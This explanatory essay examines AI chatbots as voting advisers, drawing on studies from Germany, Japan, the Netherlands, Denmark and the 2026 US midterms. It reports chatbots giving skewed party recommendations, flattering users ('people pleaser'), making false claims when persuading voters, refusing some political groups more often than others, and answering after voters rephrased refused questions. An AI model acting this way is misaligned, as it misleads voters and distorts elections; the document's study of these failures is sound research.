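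This limitation is tolerable in an adviser, because the voter can ignore the suggestion, but it would be more serious in a proxy. If Gemini had cast these votes, nearly two-thirds would have gone to parties the respondents didn't choose, a fidelity of only a little over one in three. The researchers had not asked Gemini to predict anyone's vote, so this doesn't measure how well it could do so with more information. It does show how often the party that fits a voter's policy answers can differ from the party they would vote for.

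Uninterested voters gained more because their votes matched their stated views less well, which left more to improve. But Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini those views as numbered survey answers. Someone who pays little attention to politics would have to work out a position on the trade-off between taxes and services before a chatbot could match it, and might just ask for "a party that's good for families". No respondent talked to Gemini or saw its advice. The study also leaves out people who hadn't voted, who might need advice most.

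A chatbot that only names a party could also deprive voters of useful knowledge about the parties' positions. Atkinson and Saproza count it as an advantage that voters wouldn't need to learn these positions. Wurthmann, Hagemann and Marschall (2025), in *Low Education, Low Impact?*, surveyed Wahl-O-Mat users before the 2021 election and found that learning was central to the tool's effects. Users with low or medium education reported becoming more aware of the parties' positions and differences, and those who did were more likely to say that the tool had encouraged them to vote, made them reconsider or confirmed their choice. These are self-reports, so they are fairly weak evidence of cause.

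### Why the AfD came up so often

Atkinson and Saproza offer several possible explanations. The AfD has received a great deal of media coverage, so it may appear more often than smaller parties in Gemini's training text. Gemini may also place the parties differently from the experts. In the example above, moving Party A's immigration position from 6 to 4 would lower its score from −17 to −27, and the recommendation would switch to Party B. In the same way, a model that rated the CDU/CSU softer on immigration than the experts did would switch some recommendations from the CDU/CSU to the AfD.

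Alternatively, Gemini may not be picking the nearest party. Some political scientists think voters prefer a party that takes their side firmly, even if it goes further than they would. On that view, the invented voter, who is on the restrictive side of the immigration scale, might prefer Party B at 11 to Party A, which is exactly in the middle. If Gemini works this way, its AfD recommendations follow a different theory of voting and are not simply errors. However, nobody told the voter which theory was in use.

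A mismatch in the coding of the tax question may also explain the result. The survey put lower taxes at 1 and more services at 11, the reverse of the experts' scale, so Atkinson and Saproza flipped the scale for their analysis. Their instructions to Gemini describe the flipped scale, but the researchers don't say whether the files they uploaded contained the flipped or original answers. If they uploaded the original answers, Gemini would have mistaken supporters of a bigger welfare state for supporters of lower taxes, which would push recommendations away from Die Linke and towards the right. Gemini's frequent agreement with the expert model is some evidence against such a mismatch, but it would be easy to check for.

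The models' own political leanings don't explain the result. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) put 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from 11 German elections to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, ten times each, and compared the answers with those of the parties. All six models leaned towards the left and the Greens and agreed least with the AfD. The researchers counted refusals as neutral answers, which would make the differences between parties look smaller. The study did not include Gemini, and the models it tested are now old. Even so, a model's own opinions seem to be a poor guide to the errors in its advice, since the advice here erred in favour of the AfD, the party that the earlier models agreed with least.

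That experiment measured the models' opinions. A second part of the study comes closer to testing how accurately they represent the parties' positions. When the researchers introduced themselves to a model as Friedrich Merz of the CDU, its match with the CDU/CSU rose by 8.7 percentage points. Telling models to answer as a politician had much the same effect as claiming to be one. The models evidently contained rough information about the parties' positions. Atkinson and Saproza, however, cite a 2025 version of the work as evidence that models have trouble reproducing the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers.

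*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Researchers at TU Dortmund University tested two AI tools that people could ask about the parties' programmes before the 2025 election, comparing the tools' answers with the positions the parties had given the Wahl-O-Mat. The answers deviated from those positions in a quarter of cases for wahl.chat and half for wahlweise.info, and they depended heavily on how the user asked. An adviser that gets a quarter of the positions wrong can still tell whether a voter is closer to the left or the right, but will have trouble distinguishing between parties with similar positions, as Gemini did.

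Garzia and colleagues report that party positions from voting advice applications broadly agree with those from conventional surveys, so expert placements are a reasonable standard of comparison. But sources that broadly agree across many parties could still differ by two points on one issue, and the invented voter's recommendation depended on a difference of that size. Only one model was tested, so it is also unclear whether others would favour the AfD, or whether several would share a favourite, as chatbots did before Japan's 2026 election.

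### A rule that voters can check

Publishing the Wahl-O-Mat's formula doesn't make the tool neutral. Garzia and colleagues list four choices that shape the advice from any such tool: which statements it includes, how it places the parties, how it calculates the match and how it displays the results. But someone who thinks that 38 statements chosen to divide the parties exaggerate their differences can use the full list to argue this, and a party that disputes its score can point to the statement responsible.

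With Gemini, Atkinson and Saproza could identify the tilt only by running thousands of voters through it, and even then they could only guess at the cause. Asking the chatbot for its reasons would be of limited help, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The provider can also change the model at any time, and the audit would then have to start again.

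Gemini recommended the AfD to about ten more people in every hundred than the expert model did. If being a chatbot's first choice moved votes as much as topping the list did in Frese's study, this difference would give the AfD an extra two to six votes per thousand users. An effect of that size would matter to a party close to the 5% it normally needs to enter the German parliament. The estimate is a rough guess, since Frese's study measured the effect where two parties were almost tied, and a conversation may persuade people more than a bar chart does.

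A chatbot can also help voters without matching them to parties. Garzia and colleagues describe three experiments in which researchers added a chatbot to a voting advice application to explain the statements. Users were less confused and found the tool easier to use, whatever their level of political knowledge. The language model can help an uninterested voter understand a statement about pensions, while a published formula still ranks the parties. The model could still slant an explanation, but the voter would give the answer and could see how much that answer counted.

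## Japan's 2026 election and chatbots that gave the same answer

In Germany, Gemini suggested the AfD about one and a half times as often as a matching formula did, but Atkinson and Saproza tested no other model. If each chatbot recommended a different party too often, their errors might partly cancel out across an electorate. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, found little sign of this before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. They described invented voters to five models from three companies, and all five recommended the same small party to many of the left-leaning voters.

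### Five models and one party

The prime minister had called the election at short notice, and voters had a 13-day campaign to compare eleven parties. Komine and Hamada (2026) reported in *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan's upcoming general election* that a growing number of voters were asking AI for help. Miyazaki and Hall studied the proportional ballot, on which people vote for a party instead of a candidate.

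The researchers wrote their prompts in Japanese. Each one described a man or woman living in a city or the countryside in one of 11 regions, and asked the model to search the web and name one party. Most prompts also gave the issue that mattered most to the voter and the voter's opinion on it. There was a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion on each of 12 issues, plus a version with no opinion, which made 25 policy conditions. The full set had 2 × 2 × 11 × 25 = 1,100 prompts. The researchers ran it on four models on each of the seven days up to and including election day, and on a fifth model on five of those days, for 36,300 queries in all. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which also searched posts on X.

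Opinions affected the recommendations far more than personal details did, as they should. On the issues that divide Japan's left and right most sharply, an opinion typically changed how often a model recommended a party by 50 to 98 percentage points. Gender changed it by 0.5 to 7 points, and living in a city or the countryside made hardly any difference. Oddly, left-leaning opinions pushed recommendations toward the Japanese Communist Party. The table shows how many percentage points some of these opinions added to the party's share of recommendations, compared with prompts that gave no opinion. The Grok column is for the version that searched only the web.

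| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations to politics | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Leave the constitution as it is | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Don't raise defence spending | +58 | +66 | +70 | +74 |
| Cooperate with China | +1 | +60 | +42 | 0 |
| End the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 |

Seven of the eleven parties, including the far-right Sanseito, told the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper that they wanted to ban corporate donations. A model that picked among those seven at random would have recommended each one to about 14% of the voters who wanted a ban. The Grok version that also searched X recommended the Communists to practically all of those voters. The Communists opposed changing the constitution, but so did two other left-wing parties, the Social Democrats and Reiwa Shinsengumi. The Communists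 declared themselves neutral on closer ties with China, yet two models recommended them to many voters who wanted cooperation.

The convergence didn't extend to every left-leaning opinion. The models recommended the Communists to hardly any supporters of a tax cut on food, and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the governing Liberal Democrats to people who wanted more foreign workers. The models also showed no general preference for the left. When a prompt gave no opinion, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats 41 to 50% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to name a party in more than half of cases. The models recommended the Communists in zero to 7% of these cases.

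In March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated a smaller version with four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A left-leaning opinion raised the Communists' share by roughly 40 to 60 points, averaged over all 12 issues. The election was over by then, and the models could look up the result, so the follow-up doesn't show what they would have advised during the campaign. But it makes small, cheap models an unlikely cause of the pattern.

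### Does an open website explain it?

Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) traces the chatbots' advice to which news sites are open to AI companies. Japan's major newspapers, to protect their work, tell these companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay off their sites. The Communist Party leaves its site open, including its daily newspaper, *Akahata*, so a chatbot that searches for election coverage finds plenty of the party's own reporting. Because *Akahata* looks like any other news site, the chatbot treats it as independent journalism and repeats the party's account of politics in its advice. APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, presents this as the established cause, but the experiments support it much less firmly.

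The models often cited the Communists' site. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and most of those links went to the Communists. Grok, however, cited newspapers more than any other type of source. Its web-only version linked most often to the *Nikkei*, a business daily that has sued an AI search company over its articles. The barriers evidently did not keep newspapers out of Grok's answers, yet Grok recommended the Communists more heavily than the other models did on most issues. Adding X to Grok's sources made X its most-cited site but changed each party's share by less than two points.

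Miyazaki and Hall tested the labelling step separately by asking four models to classify 30 web pages as news or public relations, 100 times with web search and 100 times without. GPT-4o Mini labelled *Akahata* as news more than 90% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini did so less than 10% of the time. Gemini did so 7% of the time without search and 36% with it, and Grok did so 22% of the time without search and 13% with it. Most of the mislabelling was therefore by GPT-4o Mini, but on most issues that model gave the Communists the smallest boost. If mislabelling caused the recommendations, its boost should have been the largest. "News" may not be the wrong label anyway, since *Akahata* does publish news.

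The most direct test of whether search matters came on 11 March, when the researchers gave the original models the same 1,100 prompts with web search on and with it off. Even without search, left-leaning opinions pushed all four towards the Communists. The effect was at least as large as before the election for GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much smaller for Gemini and GPT-5 Mini. Among the stronger models, the boost was 56 points with search and 60 without for GPT-5.4, and 43 with and 42 without for Claude. Search may have strengthened the tendency in some models, but most already had it. The party's open site could have influenced the models earlier, by supplying training text. That would explain why models from different companies agree, but none of the experiments tests it.

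The form of the question may also explain part of the convergence. Suppose a model associates opposition to constitutional change with three parties, the Communists at 40%, the Social Democrats at 35% and Reiwa at 25%. If it can name only one party and always picks the strongest association, it will name the Communists for every voter who opposes constitutional change. Five models with the same slight lean would then look almost unanimous. The prompts also listed the parties in a fixed order, with the Communists ahead of both Reiwa and the Social Democrats. The order can't explain why the models hardly ever named the Communists for right-leaning voters, but it could have settled ties, and shuffling the list would have shown whether it did.

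### The Dutch and Danish tests

Miyazaki and Hall's voters had only one opinion each, and a chatbot that knew more about them might have told similar parties apart. The Dutch data protection authority used fuller profiles before the October 2025 general election. It gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat, then compared the chatbots' advice with the advice from two established voting advice applications (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*).

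When the Dutch privacy watchdog tested chatbots as voting aids, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came top in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). The PVV came top in about 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Parliament had fifteen parties, so the two would have come top in about 13% of cases if the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party. The Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB were among the parties that almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

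These errors helped one party on the left and one on the right, mostly at the expense of the centre, so a check for left-right bias could have missed them. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a chatbot picks a "safe choice" on the user's side of politics and has trouble telling apart parties that agree on most issues. The two parties that benefited might look safe because polls had them winning the most seats. But size can't be the whole explanation, because in Japan, the models chose the Communists over the Centrist Reform Coalition, a larger left-of-centre party.

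In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba in February and March 2026. They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a voting advice questionnaire. The models disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, gives no percentages for these recommendations, so the size of the tilt can't be compared with the Dutch one.

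The Danish researchers gave the models no background information, so the models had only their training to draw on. An open party website that turns up in live searches therefore can't explain why the models over-recommended the three parties. The models' own opinions don't explain it either, at least not directly. When the models answered political questions themselves, their answers were close to the positions of the Social Democrats and The Alternative, and neither is among those three parties.

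### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose a share *a* of all voters follow an adviser, and the advice sends *d* percentage points more of them to a party than would otherwise have voted for it. The party's share of the vote then changes by

shift = a × d.

If a tenth of voters follow advice that tilts 10 points toward a party, that party gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. That is 10 votes in a town of 1,000 voters and 10,000 votes in an electorate of a million. The gain in points doesn't depend on the number of voters, so a larger electorate offers no protection.

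Independent errors behave differently. Suppose each follower has a separate adviser, which has a 5% chance of wrongly adding a vote for the party and a 5% chance of wrongly taking one away. These errors average out to zero, and with N voters their typical net effect, as a share of the electorate, is

√(0.1 × a / N).

If a tenth of voters follow the advice, that comes to about 0.3 points in the town but only 0.01 points in the electorate of a million. Voters get wrong advice equally often in both, but the errors almost completely cancel out in the larger electorate.

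The share of voters who follow advice is much smaller than the share who ask for it. Hall cites a survey in which one in five Americans said they asked ChatGPT about politics. If a fifth of voters ask and 4% of those change their vote as a result, then *a*, the share who follow advice, is 0.8%, and a 10-point tilt moves the result by less than a tenth of a point. The 4% is the middle of the range that Frese and colleagues found for voting advice applications. Japan's result is at least compatible with a small effect, since the Communists lost four of their eight seats, according to Japan Press Weekly (2026).

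If the same fifth of voters let the system cast their votes without checking them, *a* would be 20% and the party would gain two points. The model's bias would be unchanged, but these voters would now be following its answer instead of ignoring it.

### Would a choice of models help?

One apparent remedy is to spread voters across many models. The effect on a party is then the average of the models' tilts, weighted by how many voters follow each, so only tilts in opposite directions cancel.

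The Japanese results show that using a variety of models helps most where the models differ. If voters who wanted to ban corporate donations had split evenly among the four models in the table, that opinion would still have raised the Communists' share by 76 points, compared with 98 if they had all used Grok. On China, where the models disagreed, an even split would have cut the effect from 60 points with GPT-5 Mini to 26.

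*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models from different companies. As models improve, a choice between leading providers may therefore offer less variety than it seems to.

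The loss can be put as a number. If the errors of K models have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent models would. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds a correlation of about 0.40 between models from different families. Ten such models are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.5. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which makes the three together worth about 1.2. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, so that figure could be off. The paper's suggested causes are overlapping training text, similar training from human feedback and similar designs. As early as 2021, *On the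 Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned of homogenization from shared training data.

Two good advisers should often agree, so agreement alone doesn't prove a fault. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of too much agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are included. For advice to voters, the parties' recorded positions are a reasonable baseline. If only one party wants what the voter wants, it is fine for every model to recommend that party. But if seven parties want it and the models nearly always pick the same one, their choice depends on something other than the preferences the voter gave.

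Different models can also reach different conclusions from the same source. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, first gave models a Swiss voting advice questionnaire. Agreement among leading models from 19 families was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% among politicians within a single party. He then gave nine models the government's official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or a no. Gemini refused 98% of the time in the main test, leaving eight to compare. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision 47 times, though it may have memorized some of the results in training. Grok voted yes only three times and Mistral's model eight times, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

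This is good evidence that a shared source doesn't force models to vote alike, but variety among models won't necessarily make the result fairer. Grok's tendency to vote no would cancel out only if another model had an equally strong tendency to vote yes. Even then, Grok would vote no on proposals its users supported.

Asking a second chatbot may not help an individual voter much either. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had judged independently. Supporters of a party that chatbots almost never recommend, such as the Dutch Christian Democrats, are in a similar position to the applicants who got no interview.

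Hall suggests improving the sources instead. Election commissions or other neutral bodies could publish a machine-readable database of party positions, and newspapers could license their articles to AI companies. He also expects parties to start writing their websites for chatbots. If a few models advise most voters, a party whose website influences those models can reach most voters. The database would also be a shared source, so a mistake in it could mislead every model at once. But a party could find its own entry and have it corrected, which it can't do with a model's training.

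The Dutch authority wants providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice at all. When a chatbot refuses only some voters, it can refuse some political groups more often than others. GPT-5 Mini refused 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, but only 16% of left-leaning voters overall.

When several parties hold the same position, a chatbot could name all of them instead of choosing one, since neither better data nor licensed newspapers would settle the choice. A voter who cared only about banning corporate donations would get a list of seven parties, from the Communists to Sanseito, and would have to decide what else mattered.

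## Chatbots as advisers in the 2026 United States midterms

The voters in the German and Japanese studies were either survey respondents or fictional, and none of them saw the advice. In the United States, people were uploading photos of their ballots to chatbots for advice months before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Voters have reason to seek help, because an American ballot can list dozens of contests, many of them for local offices that get little news coverage. California's primary had 61 candidates for governor alone.

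### How many people asked

About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed in October said they were using chatbots to find information about the midterms. Most of this group wanted facts, such as a candidate's position on an issue, and only 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Those who wanted such suggestions were therefore about 3% of all adults.

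Other polls produced larger numbers by asking broader questions. In May, 15% of registered voters told the polling firm Change Research that they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026)). In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% sometimes did. But 63% were not comfortable using one to help choose a candidate.

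Pew's 3% is the best estimate for voting advice, because it measures actual use shortly before the election. It may still be too low. About 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above search results, and those who get election information that way may not count it as using a chatbot. When a British survey asked about chatbots and AI search together, one adult in five had used them for information about recent elections, according to *voters are using ai to fact check*. The American polls were all taken before election day, so they can't show how many people voted as a chatbot suggested.

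### A ballot in West Virginia

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT one September evening. Johnson first had the chatbot list every race, then told it that it had once refused to discuss politics with him. This time ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but that it could investigate the candidates using criteria he chose.

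Johnson told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, but votes for a Democrat or a third party if the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. For the Senate race, ChatGPT described the record of the Republican incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito, including her support for more border enforcement funding. It had found less about her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and told Johnson that it had avoided filling the gap with generic Democratic positions.

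That was careful, but it left him with a detailed account of one candidate and a thin one of the other. Incumbents have voting records and challengers often don't, so an adviser that sticks to the evidence will describe incumbents more fully. Whether this helps them depends on whether the voter likes the record.

### What the companies promised and what the chatbots did

OpenAI referred NPR to its election policy, in which it promises to monitor its models for bias and keep ChatGPT's answers politically neutral. Anthropic has said that Claude should help people "reach their own conclusions rather than steer them toward a particular viewpoint". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their chatbots to avoid political questions that could expose a bias, according to *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

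Voters could often get past a refusal by rephrasing the question. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's May primary was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting histories, then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a picture of her ballot and asked whom to vote for, but Claude declined. She then asked for links to progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, because she wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman reached the general election.

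When a libertarian asks "Who is the most libertarian?", the question amounts to "Whom should I vote for?" The refusal therefore doesn't prevent a recommendation, but it does make the voter supply the standard, much as the delegate model requires. Claude likewise took Taylor's goal as given, but its advice also depended on a forecast of which candidates could win, which she had no easy way to check.

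Miyazaki and Hall found a similar pattern in their Japanese test, where OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused far less often when voters gave a left-leaning opinion than when they gave none. Refusals also varied by company. When voters gave no opinion, Google's Gemini usually named nobody, while xAI's Grok often named the governing party. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates to Americans and getting facts about voting wrong.

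### Why the accuracy tests disagree

Tests of how often chatbots got facts wrong produced very different results. For *AI and Elections* (2026), States United, a nonprofit that works on election administration, put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in two rounds, and the error rate fell to zero by the second. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a far worse result from Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports a result between the two.

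| Test | Systems and questions | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | ChatGPT and Google; 497 answers on registration and election dates in six states | Any incorrect factual claim | 8.2% (ChatGPT), 6.9% (Google) |
| States United, early 2026 | ChatGPT and Google; 402 answers to a wider set of questions, mostly about three states | Any incorrect factual claim | 0% |
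| Forum AI, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok; over 3,100 questions on many news topics | Any factual error | Nearly 36% of election answers |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | As above | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% of election answers |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Six models; 900 English answers on voting rules in ten states | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |

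The finding of zero errors in the second round needs careful interpretation, partly because Google began replacing its written summaries of election questions with lists of links partway through the round. All 79 answers that States United collected through one Google account were such lists, which make no factual claims and so can't contain false ones. Excluding them leaves at most 323 written answers. Finding no errors in 323 independent answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1% (roughly 3 divided by 323). The second round also used different questions. Even so, a fall from around 8% to 1% or less would be real progress.

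However, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Such omissions matter more for advice than for general information, because a chatbot cannot recommend a candidate it has missed. The worst results came from Arizona, where at least nine people were running and others could still join. By November the ballots were final, and a voter who uploaded a photo of the ballot, as Taylor did, would largely avoid the problem.

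Forum AI's 90% failure rate comes from a stricter measure, since an answer failed if it fell short on any one of three counts. Suppose 36% of answers contain an error and, using invented figures, 60% are biased and 60% use poor sources. If these faults occur independently, only about 10% of answers (0.64 × 0.4 × 0.4) would pass. The 36% error rate may also partly reflect the length of the answers. If each factual claim has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with three claims contains an error about 6% of the time, while one with twenty contains an error about 33% of the time. A chatbot could therefore do well on short answers about registration deadlines and badly on long answers about a candidate's record, even if it is equally reliable per claim.

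De la Fuente and colleagues counted an answer as complete only if it included the deadlines and exceptions that could get a ballot rejected, and 16% of the English answers failed because they left out such details. Another 12% were wrong or outdated. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. The researchers deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for the country as a whole. They also tested five of the six models through developer APIs instead of the public apps, which may have extra safeguards for elections.

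Performance varied widely between chatbots. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, and the other four between 61% and 66%. The average fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. A Spanish-speaking voter who relies on a chatbot is therefore more likely to miss a required step than an English-speaking voter, though both might find the answers equally convincing.

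All these tests check facts, but a chatbot could get every fact right and still recommend a candidate who doesn't suit the voter, as the German comparison with a matching formula suggested.

### An adviser that agrees with its user

Adam Johnson called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Researchers call this habit of agreeing with the user sycophancy. It is hard to define for a voting adviser, which is supposed to start from the voter's views. If Johnson had told ChatGPT that he held right-wing views on immigration, it should have changed its assessment of which candidate suited him, but not its account of how Capito had voted. Sycophancy is a problem when the voter's leanings affect what the chatbot presents as fact or which facts it mentions.

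De la Fuente and colleagues came close to testing the first of these. They asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims about local elections, such as claims about voting machines or noncitizen voting. The models usually contradicted the claim, and none affirmed it more than 4% of the time, which is consistent with a report by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Gemini and Muse Spark hedged more often, in 18% and 22% of cases. This is good evidence against the crudest kind of sycophancy, at least on well-known false claims that the companies have had years to prepare for. But each test was a single question, and the researchers note that a longer argument might eventually get a model to agree.

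Selective emphasis is harder to detect, since every sentence may be true. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that reinforces a voter's existing leaning, leaving people more confident without having learned much. Robert Siebelink, a Californian who filled in his ballot with Claude in under half an hour, called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". He may be right, but a voter whose chatbot had only reinforced his existing leaning would probably feel just as well informed.

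Sycophancy has one useful side effect. A chatbot that tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear doesn't push them all towards the same candidate, so its errors are less likely to favour one side the way they did in Japan. But voters don't get the reason to reconsider that a good adviser might have given them.

### Judging what is good for the voter

Fulay and colleagues connect sycophancy with the delegate role, since a model that follows people's current wishes may neglect their long-term interest in accurate information. Their 2025 experiment tested the alternative, a trustee that estimates how well off a voter would be under each outcome. The models voted on ten contested proposals, such as universal healthcare, stricter abortion rules and longer prison terms for violent crime, and on five where experts largely agree, including vaccination and fluoride in water. The researchers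 also wrote a reversed version of each proposal, so that a model's tendency to say yes would not be mistaken for a political opinion.

Besides adding up a voter's welfare over six five-year periods, they tried a simpler formula with only two scores for each option:

U = α · u_short + (1 − α) · u_long

Take a coal worker voting on limits to carbon emissions, with invented scores. A yes vote scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no vote scores 60 and 50. If α is 0.8, so that the short term dominates, yes gets 48 and no gets 58, and the model votes no. If α is 0.2, yes gets 72 and no gets 52, and the model votes yes. (A high α favours the short term here but the long term in the six-period formula. The paper's graphs average the two methods across values of α, which makes sense only if the researchers reversed one of the scales.)

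The formula makes the trade-off between present and future explicit, but all four scores still come from the model. The table shows how often GPT-4o's votes matched its default, the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent.

| Proposal | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Universal healthcare | 65% | 100% |
| More immigration | 66% | 98% |
| Higher minimum wage | 65% | 95% |
| Stricter abortion rules | 51% | 66% |
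| Longer sentences for violent crime | 59% | 54% |

On five of the ten contested proposals, the trustee figure was 100% after rounding. GPT-4o cast essentially the same vote for all hundred invented voters, even though they differed in party, income and background. A change of instructions was enough to produce this homogenization within a single model.

The trustee changed the votes of poorer people and Republicans more often than those of other voters. Across the four models, agreement with the default on contested proposals rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. Poorer and Republican voters also moved furthest towards the experts on the other five proposals, where agreement among Republican profiles rose from 68% to 87%. The same instruction produced both shifts, though someone who trusts the experts may see the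 second as a benefit.

Some results went the other way. GPT-4o mini's agreement with its default on tariffs fell from 64% to 3%, and the researchers found that its scores on that question changed with the wording. They suspect that the model was too weak for the task. On contested questions, the two larger models shifted more than their smaller versions, by 15 points versus 13 for the Claude models and 20 versus 10 for OpenAI's. So the shift may not disappear as models improve, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

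A real voter can ask a chatbot to act as a delegate or a trustee without noticing the difference. Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate, which is a delegate's task. Someone who asks which candidate would be best for their family over the next twenty years is asking for a trustee. A promise of neutrality is harder to keep in the second case, because the answer depends on some idea of what makes a family better off.

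### How far a conversation moves people

Two large studies from December 2025, both involving David Rand of Cornell University, measured how much chatbots can change people's minds. In one of them, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The models persuaded people mostly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were false.

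*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

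The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade, while Johnson's ChatGPT did not, so the results don't measure the effect of ordinary voting advice. They do show how a company, or anyone else who controlled a model's instructions, could use it to influence voters. A shift of a few points on a 100-point scale also doesn't mean that a few percent of votes change, since most people whose views move slightly still vote as they had intended.

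Few people were exposed to chatbot voting advice in 2026. If 3% of voters had asked for suggestions and all of them had followed advice that tilted 10 points towards one party, that party would have gained 0.3 points, though in reality many would have ignored the advice. Statewide races are seldom that close, but school board elections may be. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for such contests, which get little news coverage and so give voters little else to compare the answer with.

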